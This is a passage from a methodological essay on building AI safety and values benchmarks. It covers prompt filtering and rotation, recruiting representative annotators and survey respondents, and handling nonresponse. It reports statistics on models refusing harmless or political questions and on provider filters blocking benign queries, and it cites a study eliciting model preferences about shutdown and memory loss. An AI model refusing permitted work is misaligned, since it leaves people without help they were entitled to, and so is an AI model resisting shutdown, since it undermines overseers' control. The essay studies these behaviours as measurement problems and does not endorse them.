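Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run a single model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Tests that require human graders cost more. If all current models pass the same 9,900 of 10,000 prompts, running the full set on each new version spends 99% of the budget on prompts that will probably show no difference between models.

Removing prompts that two models both pass loses no evidence about which model is safer, because that evidence comes only from prompts that one passes and the other fails. The shorter test is just as sensitive and frees resources for new prompts or repeated runs.

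Filtering also helps when a test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly everything right. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) suggest that anyone who wants a harder version of *SafetyBench*, their set of 11,435 multiple-choice safety questions in Chinese and English, could "remove some easy questions that most LLMs get right". This would spread out the scores without making the remaining questions harder.

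The weakness of these arguments is that evaluators filter with old models and then test new ones. A new model may fail prompts that every earlier model passed, perhaps because its developer trained it to be more obliging, and evaluators will miss this regression if those prompts have been removed. The random share of passed prompts is therefore worth keeping even when nobody needs the failure rate on the whole pool, because evaluators can use it to detect regressions that are common enough to appear in the sample.

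### Disputed, sensitive and repeated items

A strong model sometimes fails a question because the question is ambiguous or contains an error, so a filter that keeps the failures also collects flawed questions. On the two datasets for which they had five people's labels for each example, Phang and colleagues found that people agreed less about the surviving examples when the adversary, the model used for filtering, was stronger. Those examples could have been difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled.

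Evaluators often respond with another filter. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks an automated audit had flagged as defective raised the average model's score on DABstep, a test of data-analysis agents, by roughly 13 percentage points. Removing only tasks with major problems still shifted scores by several points. The higher scores may well be more accurate, since models shouldn't be penalized for failing broken tasks, but they aren't comparable with scores on the original tasks.

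Dropping every disputed item goes too far because it can hide failures. Suppose a model fails on 3% of clear prompts and 20% of borderline ones, and a tenth of the prompts are borderline. Its overall failure rate is 4.7%, but an evaluator who drops the borderline prompts will report 3%. Judges also disagree more about responses than about prompts, and responses differ between models, so dropping disputed items can leave each model tested on a different set of prompts. MLCommons says that benchmarks often quietly exclude prompts that the kind of AI judge it uses can't score confidently. It plans to send such cases to qualified human reviewers instead.

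Zhang and colleagues rechecked only the questions on which GPT-4 disagreed with the answer on file, because 97 of 100 sampled questions on which it agreed were correct. This saved a lot of work but slightly favored GPT-4, since reviewers could fix or remove bad questions that counted against it but not those that counted only against other models. GPT-4 finished nearly 10 points ahead of the next model. Only about 3% of the unchecked questions were wrong, so the bias probably accounts for no more than about 3 of those points.

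Zhang and colleagues also made a version of SafetyBench for commercial Chinese models, whose programming interfaces reject many sensitive queries. They removed Chinese questions with "highly sensitive keywords", then chose 300 from each of seven categories, partly because of limits on how fast they could send queries. The resulting 2,100 questions can show how well a company's system answers what its filter is likely to let through, but not how the model handles the removed questions. (Prompts that a provider blocks during the test itself are a form of nonresponse, which a later section covers.)

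The removal seems to have made little difference to the scores of models tested on both sets. GPT-4 scored 89.0% on all the Chinese questions and 89.7% on the subset, and Qwen-chat-7B scored 73.0% and 71.9%. But the commercial systems for which Zhang and colleagues made the subset, such as Baidu's ErnieBot, have no score on the full set, so nobody can check whether the removal raised their scores. Researchers may also treat the subset as the whole benchmark. Kaur, for example, used 2,100 as the size of SafetyBench when comparing the statistical power of eight test suites.

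Weighting the remaining prompts can't make up for the removed ones. If a prompt is too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can keep it in a private set and report the results separately. If it is illegal to send to a model, the evaluator can only narrow the target population to exclude it.

Removing duplicates requires deciding what counts as a copy. Zhu and colleagues scored how similar prompts were in meaning on a scale up to 1, and removed one of any pair that scored above 0.75. Their software agent usually chose a threshold of 0.9, which they thought left too many repeats. Without deduplication, the final benchmark would have had 46,534 prompts, about twice as many. A low threshold can remove requests that share a topic but differ in an important detail, such as whether the person asking about a drug overdose is a nurse or a worried parent.

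### Rotating the prompts in AILuminate

Datasets also need filtering after publication, because models improve and developers may train on the prompts. In April 2026, MLCommons described a procedure it was still building that year for replacing prompts in AILuminate. Staff will retire each prompt based on its measured performance instead of on a fixed schedule. Warning signs include prompts that no longer distinguish between models, scores that have reached the maximum, and prompts whose results have become correlated with each other.

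Reserve prompts will then replace the retired ones. After each change, the system will recalculate the balance of the 12 hazards, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language. The order for the next batch will include prompts to fill any gaps, and volunteers and members of the public will contribute as well as hired specialists. MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it was included.

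Most benchmarks have nothing comparable. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, which gave 26 benchmarks a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. MLCommons's own benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75, partly because MLCommons keeps the grading prompts private and holds others in reserve.

Rotating prompts makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model fails on 240 of 12,000 prompts, or 2%. The evaluator retires 3,000 prompts that every current model passes and adds 3,000 harder ones, of which this model fails 180. Its failure rate rises to 3.5% although the model has not changed. A new model that fails on 3% of the new set is safer by this test, but its score looks worse than the 2% that the old model's developer published.

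Leaked prompts are easier to replace than saturated ones. If the evaluator swaps the whole set for a reserve set drawn at random from the same pool, the new prompts represent the same population and the expected score doesn't change, except that models lose the advantage of having seen the old prompts. Replacing saturated prompts with harder ones changes the population. Keeping the spread of difficulty constant helps only if the evaluator measures difficulty on a fixed scale. If "difficult" means difficult for the latest models, the test gets harder as models get safer, and scores could stay flat through years of progress.

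Exam boards deal with this by repeating some questions, called *anchor items*, from one year's paper to the next. If the new candidates do better on the anchors, the board knows that the candidates have improved, not just that the paper was easier. MLCommons plans to use item response theory, the statistical method behind many such exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker together. To be placed on one scale, two versions of a test must share some prompts or some models. MLCommons doesn't mention anchor prompts in its announcement. Without anchor prompts, an evaluator can rerun older models on each new version, but only while the developers still offer those models.

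## Recruiting the people whose values and judgments are recorded

Replacing the prompts in a dataset doesn't change whose opinions it records. A values dataset needs both *respondents*, who give their own opinions for the evaluator to compare with the model's answers, and *annotators*, or raters, who read the model's answers and say which they prefer or which are harmful. For example, an evaluator might compare a model's views on abortion with those of 5,000 respondents, then pay 40 annotators to judge whether its explanations are offensive. Each group has its own sampling frame and inclusion probabilities, so the respondents could represent the public very well even if the annotators represent it very poorly.

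### Respondents from national surveys

The cheapest way to get good respondents is to reuse a survey that someone else has paid for. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy and health. An evaluator can compare a model's answers with those of the US public or of any of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

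Pew draws households at random from the US Postal Service's list of delivery addresses and invites them to join a panel of about 10,000 members. It pays panelists, and it reaches households without internet access by phone or gives them tablets. Some households decline, so Pew also supplies weights to correct the sample. Santurkar and colleagues used these weights to calculate the share of people who chose each answer. Of the routes described here, Pew's panel comes closest to a probability sample of a country's adults, though it covers only one country and misses people without a postal address.

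In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 questions in Pew's international surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey, an academic project that has tracked beliefs in many countries for decades. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The survey's organizers translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language or be unable to take part.

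Durmus and colleagues found that an Anthropic model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

### What a reused survey loses

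A survey can represent a country's adults well and still produce an unrepresentative dataset, because the dataset's builders make further selections, such as which questions to include. Santurkar and colleagues picked polls to cover a range of topics, and for one experiment they used only 500 highly contentious questions. About 86% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA come from Pew, so the dataset mostly reflects what an American organization thought worth asking about. Nobody drew either set of questions from a list of everything people have opinions on. Both datasets' scores are averages over questions, so topics with more questions count for more, as in BBQ.

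Countries are also compared on different sets of questions, because Durmus and colleagues compare a model with a country only on questions that pollsters asked there. Suppose a model scores 80 for similarity to each of two countries on questions about technology, and 60 on questions about religion. If pollsters asked equal numbers of both kinds of question in the first country but only the technology questions in the second, the model scores 70 for the first and 80 for the second. It appears closer to the second country although it is equally close to both on each topic. An evaluator can avoid this by using only questions that all the countries answered, but this leaves fewer questions.

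Combining samples from several countries raises a different problem, which is how much weight each country should get. If a survey interviews 1,000 adults in a country with 500 million adults and 1,000 in a country with 5 million, each respondent represents 500,000 adults in the first country and 5,000 in the second. An unweighted average across all respondents gives the two countries equal weight, while weighting by adult population gives each adult equal weight. Either can be a sensible choice, but evaluators need to say which they are using.

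Dataset builders may also drop the survey weights. Durmus and colleagues divide the number of respondents who chose each answer by the number who answered the question, so every respondent counts equally. This does little harm where the sample resembles the population, but pollsters often interview extra people from small groups to report on those groups separately. Suppose half of a country's 1,000 interviews take place in a region with 10% of its people. If 60% of respondents in the region support a policy and 20% support it elsewhere, the unweighted figure is 40% and the weighted figure is 24%. A model that matched the country's actual opinion would look wrong by 16 percentage points.

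### Online panels, crowdworkers and volunteers

National surveys record people's opinions on public questions but not their judgments of chatbot answers, so evaluators usually recruit people online to collect those judgments. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people fill in a survey about their values, then talk to 21 language models and rate the responses.

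PRISM's sampling frame was Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Kirk and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults by two routes. For the UK and the US, they used samples matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people each. For other countries, they set up 33 separate studies, one for each country with more than one eligible worker. They gave each study a quota to get similar numbers of participants from each world region, and balanced men and women where possible. Without the quotas, Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of the places.

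A quota fixes how many people of each kind take part but not which ones, so each person's probability of inclusion remains unknown. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM's participants, who were born in 75 countries, are still disproportionately White, Western and educated. In late 2023, 84% of them had already used a language model, directly or within another product. The people PRISM recruited in Kenya, for instance, are English-speaking Kenyans who do paid online studies. Their views on religion or family could differ from those of other Kenyans of the same age and gender. Even the UK and US samples differed from the census, and the researchers could only partly correct the differences.

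Earlier datasets often relied on far fewer people. Anthropic's 2022 collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers has 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the labels. The comparisons can give a precise picture of those 28 people's preferences. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork site, are younger and more educated than the general population. Some crowdworkers also decline to rate very sensitive material, which makes the remaining judgments less representative on the topics that matter for safety.

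Volunteers can supply much larger samples. The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories, who could use the site in ten languages. These people found the website and chose to take part, rather than being sampled from a list, and most were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties. The data show that moral choices vary between visitors from different countries. But the data have the same problem as the *Literary Digest* poll, and it is worse here because the magazine knew whom it had invited.

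### Meta's attempt at quotas in five countries

The Community Alignment dataset shows how difficult it is to improve recruitment, even with money. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta hired the annotators through a data-labeling company, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education.

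Meta gave the company target figures for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The targets were meant to reflect people who use generative AI in each country, not all adults, though Meta had to rely on national figures for ethnicity. The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but not everyone it invited finished the work. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Many people over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, and people in this age group made up only 4% of annotators in India and 12% in the United States.

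Language requirements narrowed the sampling frame further. Annotators outside India had to be native speakers of their country's main language, while those in India worked in Hindi or English. Everyone also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's staff had to check the annotators' written explanations. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where people speak no English. They think the English requirement may also have made it harder to recruit people with less education.

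During training and data collection, the organizers removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. Some had picked irrelevant answers in attention tests where only one option responded to the prompt. Such checks are necessary but are also part of the inclusion route, since people who struggle with the software or with written English may fail them more often.

Meta tried to correct the imbalance with a second round of recruitment aimed at the missing groups. The researchers then selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were within 10 percentage points of the targets. They gave up on balancing education. The share of annotators with at least a post-secondary degree fell from 82% to 74% in the Indian subset, but it changed by about three points or less in the other four countries, including a slight rise in France. Zhang and colleagues therefore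 avoid calling the subset representative.

The main recruitment routes compare as follows.

| Dataset | How people entered | People | Countries | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Random draw of addresses, then a panel | Thousands per poll | US | English |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Existing national surveys | Over 1,000 per country in the World Values Survey | 66 countries and regions in that survey's latest wave | Over 50 in that wave |
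| PRISM | Quotas on a paid-study website | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | English |
| Community Alignment | Hired by a labeling company to meet targets | 3,603 | 5 | 5, with some English required |
| Moral Machine | Volunteers who visited a website | Millions | 233 countries and territories | 10 |

Participant counts do not show how much each person contributed. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so a plain average over comparisons gives some people many times the influence of others. India also supplied a third of the annotators, so an average over the whole dataset depends partly on how many people were recruited in each country.

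### The answers people can choose from

Even a perfect sample of annotators can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues had 21 models respond to everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, and classified the values in the answers. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers from the same model included one with traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion or family ties. A religious annotator would usually have had to choose the best of four secular answers, and the dataset would have recorded that choice as a preference. When the researchers told a model to write four answers that reflected different values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method for the Community Alignment dataset.

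The choice of prompts limits the dataset in a similar way. Meta told a language model to avoid politics, health, hate speech and human rights in the prompts that many annotators would share. Annotators later wrote their own prompts about things that mattered to them, but usually only one person judged the answers to each prompt. The dataset's best evidence of disagreement is therefore on relatively mild topics.

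Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey with better sampling. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries to match the population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 prompts. One language model wrote all four answers. One was its ordinary answer. For the other three, the researchers prompted the model to reflect different values, then picked answers by hand and labeled them as expressing one value, its opposite or a balance between them. The researchers report that the 21 models' answers in English matched the values of only 41% of people.

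The 41% match depends on which choices the researchers counted. Their main analysis leaves out all cases where someone picked the model's ordinary answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. This was reasonable, because that answer usually expressed the same values as one of the other three, so the options favored those values. But including those choices moved people's scores toward the models' values on one of the two scales, so the match would probably have been higher than 41%. Many people in every country still preferred values other than the models', which supports the paper's main conclusion that people vary much more than models do.

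### How the choice of annotators changes a score

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same large set of answers. Group A makes up 80% of the annotators but 50% of the population, and its members rate 10% of the answers harmful. Group B makes up the rest, and its members rate 30% harmful. The two averages are

rate among annotators = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

rate in the population = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

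Hiring more annotators in the same proportions wouldn't change the first figure. Giving each member of A a weight of 0.625 and each member of B a weight of 2.5 would produce 20%, but the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted annotators, rather than 100. Weighting would also work only if B's members on the platform judged answers as B's other members would. If B is people over 55, those who are comfortable with annotation software may not be typical.

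Majority voting can worsen the effect of unrepresentative recruitment. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the population, but A supplies 80 of the 100 annotators and B supplies 20. If everyone in B and a quarter of A consider an answer harmful, only 40 annotators will vote that way and the answer will get the label "safe", even though 62.5% of the population would call it harmful.

Researchers at Google built two DICES datasets to study such disagreements. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the smaller one, in which 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. Since every rater saw every conversation, differences between groups can't come from differences in what they read. The researchers wanted equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic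 categories. This design gives small demographic groups enough raters for comparison, but a plain average over all the raters doesn't describe the US public.

After removing 19 raters for poor work, Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority vote of the other 104 with labels from the company's safety experts. The two disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts considered 30% unsafe, and only the crowd considered another 4% unsafe. Switching from expert labels to crowd labels would therefore lower the measured rate of unsafe answers by 26 percentage points without any change to the chatbot.

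The size of that gap applies only to this sample, because the researchers selected similar numbers of conversations labelled safe and unsafe. Part of the gap may also come from the voting rule. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe", but a conversation that 40% of raters found unsafe still counts as safe in a majority vote.

The evidence on demographic groups is more mixed. Latino raters agreed with one another the most by one measure, while White raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits affect safety judgments more than others. They cite an earlier experiment by Goyal and colleagues, which found that African American raters and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from people in neither group. Most of the ethnic groups in DICES had about 20 to 25 raters, so a few unusual people could noticeably change a group's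 average.

The quality check also changed the groups, removing 6 of the 29 Black raters and 5 of the 30 White raters but none of the 22 Latino raters. With such small numbers, this difference could easily be chance. But the researchers' warning signs included working very fast and giving every conversation the same label, and a sincere rater who sees little harm in any of the conversations could show both.

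Judgments can be reused for purposes their raters were not recruited for. *SimBench* takes the judgments in the larger DICES dataset, which has 990 conversations and 173 raters in the United States and India, and uses them as reference opinions that a model has to predict. A model that scores well on the "India" part of this test has predicted the answers of at most 93 raters, and those answers are weak evidence of what Indians in general consider unsafe.

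The choice of people can also change which model wins. In PRISM, one of Google's older models, PaLM 2, ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this is noise, since Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 participants also disagreed about the best model. Participants also chose their own topics, so part of the difference could reflect what people in each region asked about. (Other researchers have used PRISM and DICES to test statistical corrections for unrepresentative raters, which a later section covers.)

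### Whom the dataset should represent

All these comparisons treat the population as the standard, but researchers disagree about whether it should be. The argument for using it is strongest when a decision affects the general public. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting different samples of PRISM participants choose a model for everyone. Larger samples chose better models on average, and when only one group chose, people outside it were usually worse off. Similarly, a developer who listens only to crowdworkers may build a product that suits them better than it suits other people.

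The same experiment shows a weakness in using the average as the goal. For the US population as a whole, samples of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better models than representative samples of 100, but non-White participants were worse off. In comparisons of up to four models, no model was the first choice of more than 45% of the US sample. A score that describes the population accurately can therefore hide that most people would have preferred a different model.

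Some critics think averaging is the wrong approach. Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that communities can have conflicting ideas of what makes an output good, and that a single measure will favor whichever communities the evaluator sampled. Adding more people doesn't resolve such a conflict, and may bring in communities whose values clash even more. This is a good reason to report groups separately. But a developer releasing one model for everybody must still decide how much each group's view counts, and giving every group equal weight is as much a choice as giving every person equal weight.

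Others would give priority to the people whom an answer could hurt. If 2% of the population belongs to a religious minority, a representative sample of 300 includes about six of its members, and the other 294 can outvote them on whether a joke about their religion is demeaning. In the example with two groups, the rate of harmful answers is 20% if the target is the population and 30% if the target is group B. Giving priority to affected groups requires someone to decide who is affected, which is easy for a religious slur and much harder for advice about immigration or policing. Group members may also disagree among themselves, so a handful can't speak for the rest.

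Expertise matters more when a judgment depends on facts. A representative sample of the public can't determine whether a drug dose is dangerous, and most people won't notice a subtle flaw in chemical storage instructions. Expert labels are less authoritative when the question is whether something is offensive or politically biased. In DICES, the experts were company staff who also wrote the guidelines for raters. Their labels are good evidence of whether an answer broke the company's rules, but not of whether those rules match what users consider harmful.

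Santurkar and colleagues object to treating any population's opinions as a goal for models. A model that matched the public exactly would reproduce its prejudices, so they call OpinionQA a probe and not "a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Kirk and colleagues add that people may prefer things that are bad for them, such as chatbots that pretend to be human. These objections concern how developers should use the results. A developer who decides to depart from public opinion still needs to measure it accurately to know how far the model has departed.

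The most reasonable choice of raters depends on the claim. "Most Americans would find this answer acceptable" requires a sample of Americans, regardless of how sound their opinions are. "This answer is medically safe" requires doctors. For "this answer demeans Muslims", the judgments of Muslims should be reported separately, with enough Muslim raters to make the figure reliable. Many safety scores are published without saying whose judgment of harm they reflect, so readers can easily mistake an expert's or a crowdworker's opinion for everybody's.

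If evaluators publish each person's ratings along with that person's background, later users can weight the groups differently or look at one group alone. PRISM, DICES and Community Alignment all provide this information. Anthropic's 2022 collection has only combined judgments, which users can't separate. But users can only adjust for traits that the evaluator recorded, and only if enough people of each kind took part. For Community Alignment, Meta recorded annotators' politics but didn't balance the sample by politics. In the balanced Italian subset, 24% of people called themselves left-leaning and 10% right-leaning, although a right-wing coalition won Italy's 2022 election. About half gave no position or said they didn't think of themselves in those terms. The 290 people in this subset come close to Meta's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but their average answer to a question about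 immigration could still be far from that of Italian AI users.

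## Dealing with refusals, blocked prompts and dropouts

An evaluator can choose prompts and raters well and still get no usable result for some of them. A model may decline to give an opinion on abortion. The hosting company's filter may reject a prompt before the model receives it. An agent may run out of time, or a model may write an essay where the scoring software accepts only a single letter. A rater may skip a disturbing response or leave the project. These are all forms of nonresponse, which differs from the removals described earlier because the evaluator had already selected the item or person and tried to get a result.

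A refusal is nonresponse only if the test was meant to measure something other than whether the model refuses. If a prompt asks for instructions for making a bomb, "I can't help with that" is the outcome being measured, and the evaluator scores it as safe. The same sentence is a failure in reply to a harmless question about killing weeds. It is nonresponse in reply to a question about whether taxes should rise, because the test was meant to record an opinion and the model gave none.

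The cause of a missing result also matters. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used five question formats to ask eight models about their preferences on matters such as shutdown and loss of memory. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Hermes 3, an open model, gave usable answers only 37.1% of the time, but it rarely refused. Most of its other answers were malformed, and it hit the length limit on about a third of its responses. A longer limit might make many of Hermes's answers usable but wouldn't help with Claude's refusals. The main analysis required a score in every cell, so Hung excluded Claude, Hermes and Llama from it, and its results describe only the other five models.

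Filters can block harmless material too. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports a test of search tools in which Google blocked 409 of 6,003 harmless queries (6.8%) before they reached its model, and retrying didn't help. When the researchers resubmitted each blocked query with one passage at a time, every passage went through in 99 cases, so only the combination had triggered the filter. Other filters are less consistent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, blocked one prompt of encyclopedia text ten times in a row after letting it through twice.

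### What missing results do to a score

The bias from nonresponse has the same form as the bias from a gap in the frame:

nonresponse bias = share missing × (observed mean − missing mean).

Suppose an evaluator sends 2,000 harmful prompts to a model. The provider blocks 150 of them, and the model fails on 37 of the 1,850 that are scored, a failure rate of 2.0%. If the model would have failed on 20% of the blocked prompts, its failure rate over all 2,000 would be 3.35%, and the bias in the scored rate would be 0.075 × (2 − 20) = −1.35 percentage points.

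Suppose a provider blocks 150 of 2,000 prompts and the model fails 37 of the rest. The evaluator doesn't know how many of the blocked prompts the model would have failed, but can calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates. If the model would have passed every blocked prompt, the overall failure rate is 37 in 2,000, or 1.85%. If it would have failed all of them, the rate is 187 in 2,000, or 9.35%. These *bounds* require no assumption about the blocked prompts. For a yes-or-no outcome, the distance between them always equals the share of prompts missing, here 7.5 percentage points. Sending more prompts won't narrow the bounds unless the provider blocks a smaller share.

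Bounds can still be enough to answer a question. If the developer needs a failure rate below 3%, the model meets that target as long as it would have failed on fewer than 23 of the 150 blocked prompts.

With opinion questions, the share of missing answers is often much larger. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and agrees with the majority of the public on 60% of those, or 420. Its overall agreement is between 42% (if it would have disagreed on the other 300) and 72% (if it would have agreed on all of them). Reporting only the 60% omits this 30-point range.

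When most of a model's answers are missing, the bounds on its score can be so wide that the test has measured almost nothing. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in stories. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered. Its average is 0.02, the lowest of all, if the missing puzzles count as zeros, and nearly 1 if they count as perfect. Eisner therefore describes scores that treat missing puzzles as zeros as lower bounds. Kimi K3 lost 157 puzzles to failed connections and ranks 22nd with 0.63, although it averaged about 0.85 on the puzzles it answered.

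### When the missing results can be ignored

Using only the scored prompts is safe if the missing ones would have had the same failure rate. A brief server outage might nearly meet this condition, because it affects whichever prompts the evaluator is sending at the time.

A weaker condition, *missing at random*, holds when, among items with the same recorded characteristics, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Suppose half of the 2,000 prompts concern drugs and half concern fraud, and all 150 blocked prompts concern drugs. The model fails on 34 of the 850 scored drug prompts (4%) and 3 of the 1,000 fraud prompts. If the blocked drug prompts resemble the scored ones, the model would have failed on about 40 of the 1,000 drug prompts, and its overall failure rate would be 43 in 2,000, or 2.15%.

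That assumption is doubtful for a safety filter, which is supposed to pick out the most dangerous drug prompts, and the scored results can't test it. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated surveys for which they knew the true answer. A standard correction usually worked well when nonresponse depended only on recorded characteristics, but it failed when nonresponse depended on the missing answers themselves. In that case, intervals designed to contain the truth 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time.

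Technical failures aren't necessarily random. In Eisner's test, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on puzzles with no stated question fell from 98% at the easiest level to 57% at the hardest, where most of its connection failures also occurred. Hard tasks usually take longer, so they are more likely to hit a time limit. If the deadline is part of the task, running out of time is a failure to finish. But in a test of whether an agent will delete files without permission, a run that stopped after ten minutes doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

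### How often models decline to give opinions

Estimates of how often models decline political questions vary widely, partly because researchers define refusal differently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 declined to help with 1% of political requests and Grok 4.3 with 10%. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) found refusal rates of 7% and 85% for the same two models when users asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda also counted a response as a refusal if the model described both sides without giving its own view. By that definition, Google's Gemma refused every time and Claude Opus 4.8 92% of the time.

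The refusals also depended on who was asking. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. An average of Claude's stated positions would therefore mostly reflect its answers to the strongly conservative users.

Some researchers score a refusal as the midpoint of the scale, which makes a model that rarely answers look moderate. DeepSeek's model was asked about abortion on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means illegal in all cases. When it took a position, its answers averaged 0.1 for strongly conservative users and 8.2 for strongly liberal ones. With its many refusals scored as 5, it appears close to the center for everyone.

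Timoneda also calculated bounds on how far each model's answers shifted toward the user's politics. GPT-5.5's answers shifted by 0.79 points for each step on a five-step scale of users' politics, and by at least 0.32 however its few refusals were filled in. DeepSeek's shifted by 1.53 points, but the bounds run from −2.04 to 2.76, so the shift could be in either direction depending on how its refusals were filled in. Narrower bounds, which assume something about which users a model would answer, supported the finding of a shift for DeepSeek but not for Claude.

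Language and context also matter. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when given a short summary in German, but only 13% of the time when given the full official text. Mistral's model voted yes in 82% of its answers in Romansh, a small national language, compared with 17% in German. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, but even if all those refusals were counted as no votes, the yes share would be about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

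Researchers often respond to refusals by dropping models or questions. Barmettler excluded four models from a separate questionnaire because they refused to answer more than a quarter of its questions. To compare models on the same questions, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) dropped eight survey questions that some models wouldn't answer. Most were about controversial topics or specific institutions, and four were among the questions that human respondents had skipped most often. Dropping them makes the comparison fair to each model, but it then covers less of what people disagree about.

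### Forcing a choice

An evaluator can reduce refusals by telling the model to pick one of the listed answers. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older open models refused much more often when the prompt didn't require an answer. Without that requirement, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive.

Forcing a model to choose produces more data, but some of the preferences recorded may be ones the model would not otherwise express. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models say that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the situation. When asked for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced-choice test would have recorded a definite preference in each of those cases.

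By contrast, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "prefer not to answer" option to tests of social bias rarely changed models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points among the answers in which they did choose. How often a model abstained was also a poor guide to how biased its other answers were.

These findings are compatible. A model might say "it depends" nine times out of ten when allowed to, and split 60–40 between two groups both in the remaining cases and when forced to choose. The forced test would measure the split correctly but not show how rarely the model takes a side. The evaluator should therefore allow a neutral answer in at least part of the test and report how often the model gives it. The same problem affects the bounds of 42% and 72%, which assume that the model would have given a definite answer to each of the 300 missing questions. If it has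 no stable opinion on them, it is better to report that the model answered 70% of the questions and agreed in 60% of those than to give any single agreement rate.

### Annotators who skip or leave

Much less evidence exists on dropout among people who rate harmful content. As the previous section described, some crowdworkers decline to rate very sensitive material, and some of the people Meta invited to its five-country project never finished. Neither fact shows how these people would have judged the responses.

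Dropouts can bias the measured rate of harmful responses. By the nonresponse formula, if a fifth of the annotators leave, and they would have rated 40% of responses as harmful while the others rate 20% as harmful, the measured rate is 4 percentage points too low. If annotators can skip single items instead, the missing ratings are mainly for the most disturbing responses, and the remaining ratings of those responses come from the people who tolerate such material best.

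Annotators who drop out have usually rated some responses first. If the evaluator assigns responses in random order and keeps those ratings, they can check whether the people who left were already stricter than those who stayed. This check wouldn't reveal a change in someone's judgment just before they left. Projects shouldn't keep people in a distressing job to protect the data, so they should expect some dropout and record it.

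### A final status for every case

Pollsters have a well-developed system for keeping such records. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires a final status code for every selected case in its *Standard Definitions* (2023). The codes fall into four groups: completed interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility and ineligible cases. AAPOR has kept extending the system, most recently with *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), which covers surveys of businesses and other organizations. The codes carry over to model evaluations roughly as follows.

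| Survey status | Counterpart in a model evaluation |
|---|---|
| Complete interview | A response that the evaluator could score |
| Partial interview | An agent run with enough finished steps to score |
| Refusal | The model declines to give the opinion requested |
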